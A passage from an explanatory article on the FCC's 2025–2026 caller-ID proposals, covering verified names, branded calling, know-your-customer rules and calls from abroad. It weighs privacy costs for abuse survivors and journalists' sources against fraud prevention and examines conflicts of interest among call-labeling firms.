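Nobody along the route can change the name without breaking the signature. But the name is lost with the rest of the token when the call crosses an older link. Phone companies initially pay for RCD and may pass the cost on to callers.

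Branded calling is the commercial version. A business pays to show its name, and often its logo and reason for calling, on the screen. Some vendors use RCD and others use their own methods. The wireless trade group CTIA has an RCD-based scheme called Branded Calling ID, which T-Mobile and Verizon have added to their networks. TransNexus, which sells branded calling, says independent firms check the callers in this scheme.

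### What the FCC has proposed

| Measure | Date | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Show a verified name with any mark for an A attestation | October 2025 | Proposed |
| Check the identity data that originating providers send | October 2025 | Proposed |
| Mark calls from abroad | October 2025 | Proposed |
| Ban US numbers on calls from abroad | October 2025 | "Proposed" in the summary, but only a question in the detailed text |
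| Collect and check every customer's identity details | April 2026 | A question |
| Fine companies $2,500 per call for failing to know their customers | April 2026 | Proposed |

The FCC fears that people will see a green tick on a call with an A attestation and take it as a promise that the call is not a scam. It therefore proposes that a terminating provider that shows such a mark must also show a verified name. The Cloud Communications Alliance's *Summary of Caller Identification Further Notice* points out that this would not oblige anyone to show names. A provider could comply by removing the tick, and the FCC asks whether providers would do that.

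Originating providers that send a name would have to take "reasonable measures" to check it. The FCC asks whether a contract in which customers promise to give accurate names might be enough. Accepting that would be a mistake, because Lingo Telecom relied on a similar promise about numbers when it gave the fake Biden calls an A-level attestation, and a scammer would just as readily promise to give an accurate name.

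The gateway provider would mark calls from abroad, the companies after it would pass the mark on, and the patient's phone would display it. The FCC also asks about giving such calls their own area code. NCLC supports a ban on US numbers for foreign calls because the numbers mislead people about where a call comes from. The ban could also cover a foreign call centre that has its American client's permission to show the client's number.

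Phone companies already have to take "affirmative, effective measures" to know their customers, but can choose how. In its April 2026 proposal, the FCC asks whether they should have to collect at least a name, physical address, government ID number and second phone number from every new or renewing customer, and keep the records for four years after the customer leaves. High-volume callers would also have to say what they want the service for. The starting fine would be $2,500 a call, or almost $10 million for a case like Lingo's, which involved 3,978 calls.

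As of early December 2026, the FCC does not appear to have adopted either set of measures. Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones* describes the agency's November order, which deals with internet-calling companies' direct access to phone numbers.

### Would names work better than filters?

Phone companies could rely less on guessing from call patterns, but only if people answer when they know who is calling, verified names are hard to fake, and honest callers can get them.

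The evidence that people answer named calls comes largely from firms that sell name display. The FCC cites TransUnion, a credit bureau with a branded-calling business, for the claim that customers are "up to 105% more likely" to answer a branded call. It cites TNS for a survey in which 81% of consumers said they would answer a branded call from a company they had recently dealt with. In another survey, 73% said they would answer if they saw a name, 76% if they also saw a logo, and 78% if they saw the reason for the call as well. By these figures, the logo and call reason that vendors sell as extras add little to the effect of the name alone.

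People's behavior also seems to differ a great deal from what they say they would do. The FCC reports that as many as 88% of business calls go unanswered. If 12% are answered and branding raises that rate by the full 105%, it becomes about 25%, far below 73%. In a diary study by Munyaka and colleagues, who were not selling a caller-name service, a "Verified Caller ID" label also raised the answer rate, but most of the labeled calls still went unanswered. Names probably help, but much less than the surveys suggest.

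Some of the gain may also come from other callers' losses. In one survey the FCC cites, 92% of consumers assumed that unidentified calls were fraudulent. As more businesses display names, a clinic without one could look more suspicious than it does now. Fewer people might answer its calls, which could lower its score.

How hard a verified name is to fake depends on who checks it. The signature protects a name only after the originating provider has accepted it. TNS warned the FCC that bad actors "will exploit call origination points with the weakest protections", as they have with call signing. NCLC wants the agency to deal with rented numbers and false attestations before it adds verified names. A scammer could also register a real company whose name resembles a bank's, and a properly conducted check of the company's records would confirm the misleading name.

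Honest callers may have trouble getting the right name displayed. The clinic's legal name may be a holding company's name that its patients have never heard of. If its reminders go out through a software maker's account, the phone company may be able to verify only the software maker. The FCC raises similar problems with franchises and family plans, where the name on the account may not be the caller's. It also asks whose name should appear when a deaf person calls through a relay centre.

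### Callers with reasons to hide

The October proposal affects what the recipient sees about a caller, while the April proposal affects what the phone company knows. Some callers need to hide their identity from only the recipient or only the phone company.

When a domestic-violence shelter calls a woman who still lives with her abuser, its name on her screen could put her in danger. Under the ATIS standard for RCD, the terminating provider must not pass the name to the handset if the caller has asked for privacy. The FCC asks what its rules should require for shelters. An exception would keep the shelter's name off the screen, but the woman might then ignore the call because it is unidentified.

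The April proposal is harder on the people a shelter helps. Sood (2026) reports in *The FCC wants to make it harder to buy burner phones* that survivor-support groups warn abuse survivors could find it harder to get or keep phone service. The FCC is considering whether to reject P.O. boxes and mail-forwarding services as physical addresses because criminals use them. But many US states give survivors a substitute mailing address so that nobody can find their homes.

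A source who calls a journalist can hide her number from the journalist's screen, but her phone company still has a record of the call. A prepaid phone bought without ID protects her better because the record isn't tied to a name. The FCC asks whether its ID requirements should cover prepaid service, and lists more accurate answers to subpoenas as one of the benefits. The details that identify scammers would also identify her. CDT and EPIC (2026), two privacy groups, add that criminals could steal the data. In a letter quoted by Bode (2026) in *shaken/stir*, 16 groups cite a 2024 breach at AT&T that exposed the call and text records of roughly 110 million subscribers. If every number were tied to a verified identity, thieves who stole both the call records and the identity files could work out who had been calling a newspaper.

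A doctor who calls from her own mobile and displays the hospital's number has a smaller problem. Her carrier knows who she is but probably has no record of her right to use that number, so it should not give the call an A-level attestation, and the October rule would not require it to send a name. If the carrier sent one anyway, the patient might see the doctor's legal name beside the hospital's number. If she called from abroad, a ban on displaying US numbers on foreign calls could stop her from showing the hospital's number.

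A small charity may be unable to afford branded calling. The FCC's proposed minimum is only a name, partly because some callers have no logo, so the charity wouldn't need branded calling if its phone company checked names as part of ordinary service. But it could still look suspicious, because the FCC's warning signs include a company address that is really a home, a new website and a recently created email address. A charity that a volunteer has just started from home might have all three.

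Calls from the patient's daughter in Spain would probably show no verified name if she used a Spanish mobile, because the gateway provider knows only the foreign carrier. Her mother's phone would still show her name if she is in the contacts. If the daughter is travelling with an American mobile, a ban on calls from abroad that show US numbers could block her calls. The FCC asks whether to exempt roaming phones, and whether companies can tell their calls apart from other calls from abroad. It points to 2024 guidance from the British regulator Ofcom, which lets a call from abroad show a UK number if the caller is a UK customer with the right to use that number.

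### Is the loss of anonymity worth it?

TransNexus' *Flood of comments received for FCC's proposed KYC rules* (2026) counted about 332 early comments on the April proposal. Most seemed to come from individuals, and many in a sample objected to handing over personal details or doubted that the proposal would reduce robocalls. EFF, a digital-rights group that filed comments jointly with the American Civil Liberties Union, also argues that the plan would not reduce spam. PYMNTS's *FCC Proposal to End Anonymous Prepaid Phones Sparks Privacy Backlash* (2026) reports mounting opposition from privacy advocates. The American Bankers Association supports stricter checks to fight fraud.

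ID checks would probably help investigators more than they would prevent calls. Digital Solutions, the Denver company the FCC cut off in October, could name the three customers behind its suspicious calls, but the calls had still gone out. TransNexus also expects the rules to make enforcement easier but not to stop companies intent on carrying bad traffic.

The FCC also asks about applying stricter checks only to high-volume callers. This would spare the survivor and the source while still covering most businesses that make robocalls. The main difficulty is SIM farms, because each SIM card in one can look like an ordinary customer. Limiting bulk purchases of SIM cards might deal with them without requiring ID from everyone who buys a single phone. *Beyond the Banners* (Christensen, 2026) describes the FCC as trying to "engineer anonymity out of the network entirely". A volume threshold would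 be much narrower than that, and the case for it is much stronger.

### Firms that label calls and sell names

Hiya, First Orion and TNS score calls for large carriers and also sell services that help businesses get their calls answered, such as branded calling or label monitoring. A clinic whose calls are labeled "Scam Likely" may therefore end up paying the same company that labeled them.

Wrong labels make a firm's other products more valuable, so even a firm that never mislabels anyone on purpose has less reason to spend money on preventing them. The three firms do not seem to have answered this charge directly. The closest the industry has come is USTelecom's voluntary code, under which participating companies should not use appeals to market other services. The firms could reasonably argue that a business that has passed an identity check is less likely to be a scammer, and that carriers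 want accurate scores and might drop an engine that flagged honest callers. But carriers hear about few wrong labels, so that threat may be weak.

An auditor could test whether payment itself affects how quickly businesses lose their spam labels. The auditor would recruit businesses with similar calling records, have them all pass the same identity check, and buy branded calling for a random half. If that half lost their labels faster while their calls did not yet display the brand, the identity check could not explain the difference.

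Independent vetting, as in CTIA's scheme, at least means that the firm scoring a caller's calls doesn't also check its name, but callers may still have to join several schemes. INCOMPAS and the Cloud Communications Alliance told the FCC that a "multitude of proprietary solutions" could reduce uptake and fragment caller verification. They want every company that supports call signing to also support a non-proprietary form of RCD. A common standard would benefit their members, which compete with the largest carriers, but it would also benefit the clinic. If each network accepted only its own scheme, the clinic might have to pay several vendors to show one name to all its patients, much as it now has to appeal to several analytics firms about one number.

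A common standard would not reach everyone either, because older links cannot carry signed names. The rural clinic with the old switch could have its name checked, pay for the service and still appear as only a number on most of its patients' phones.
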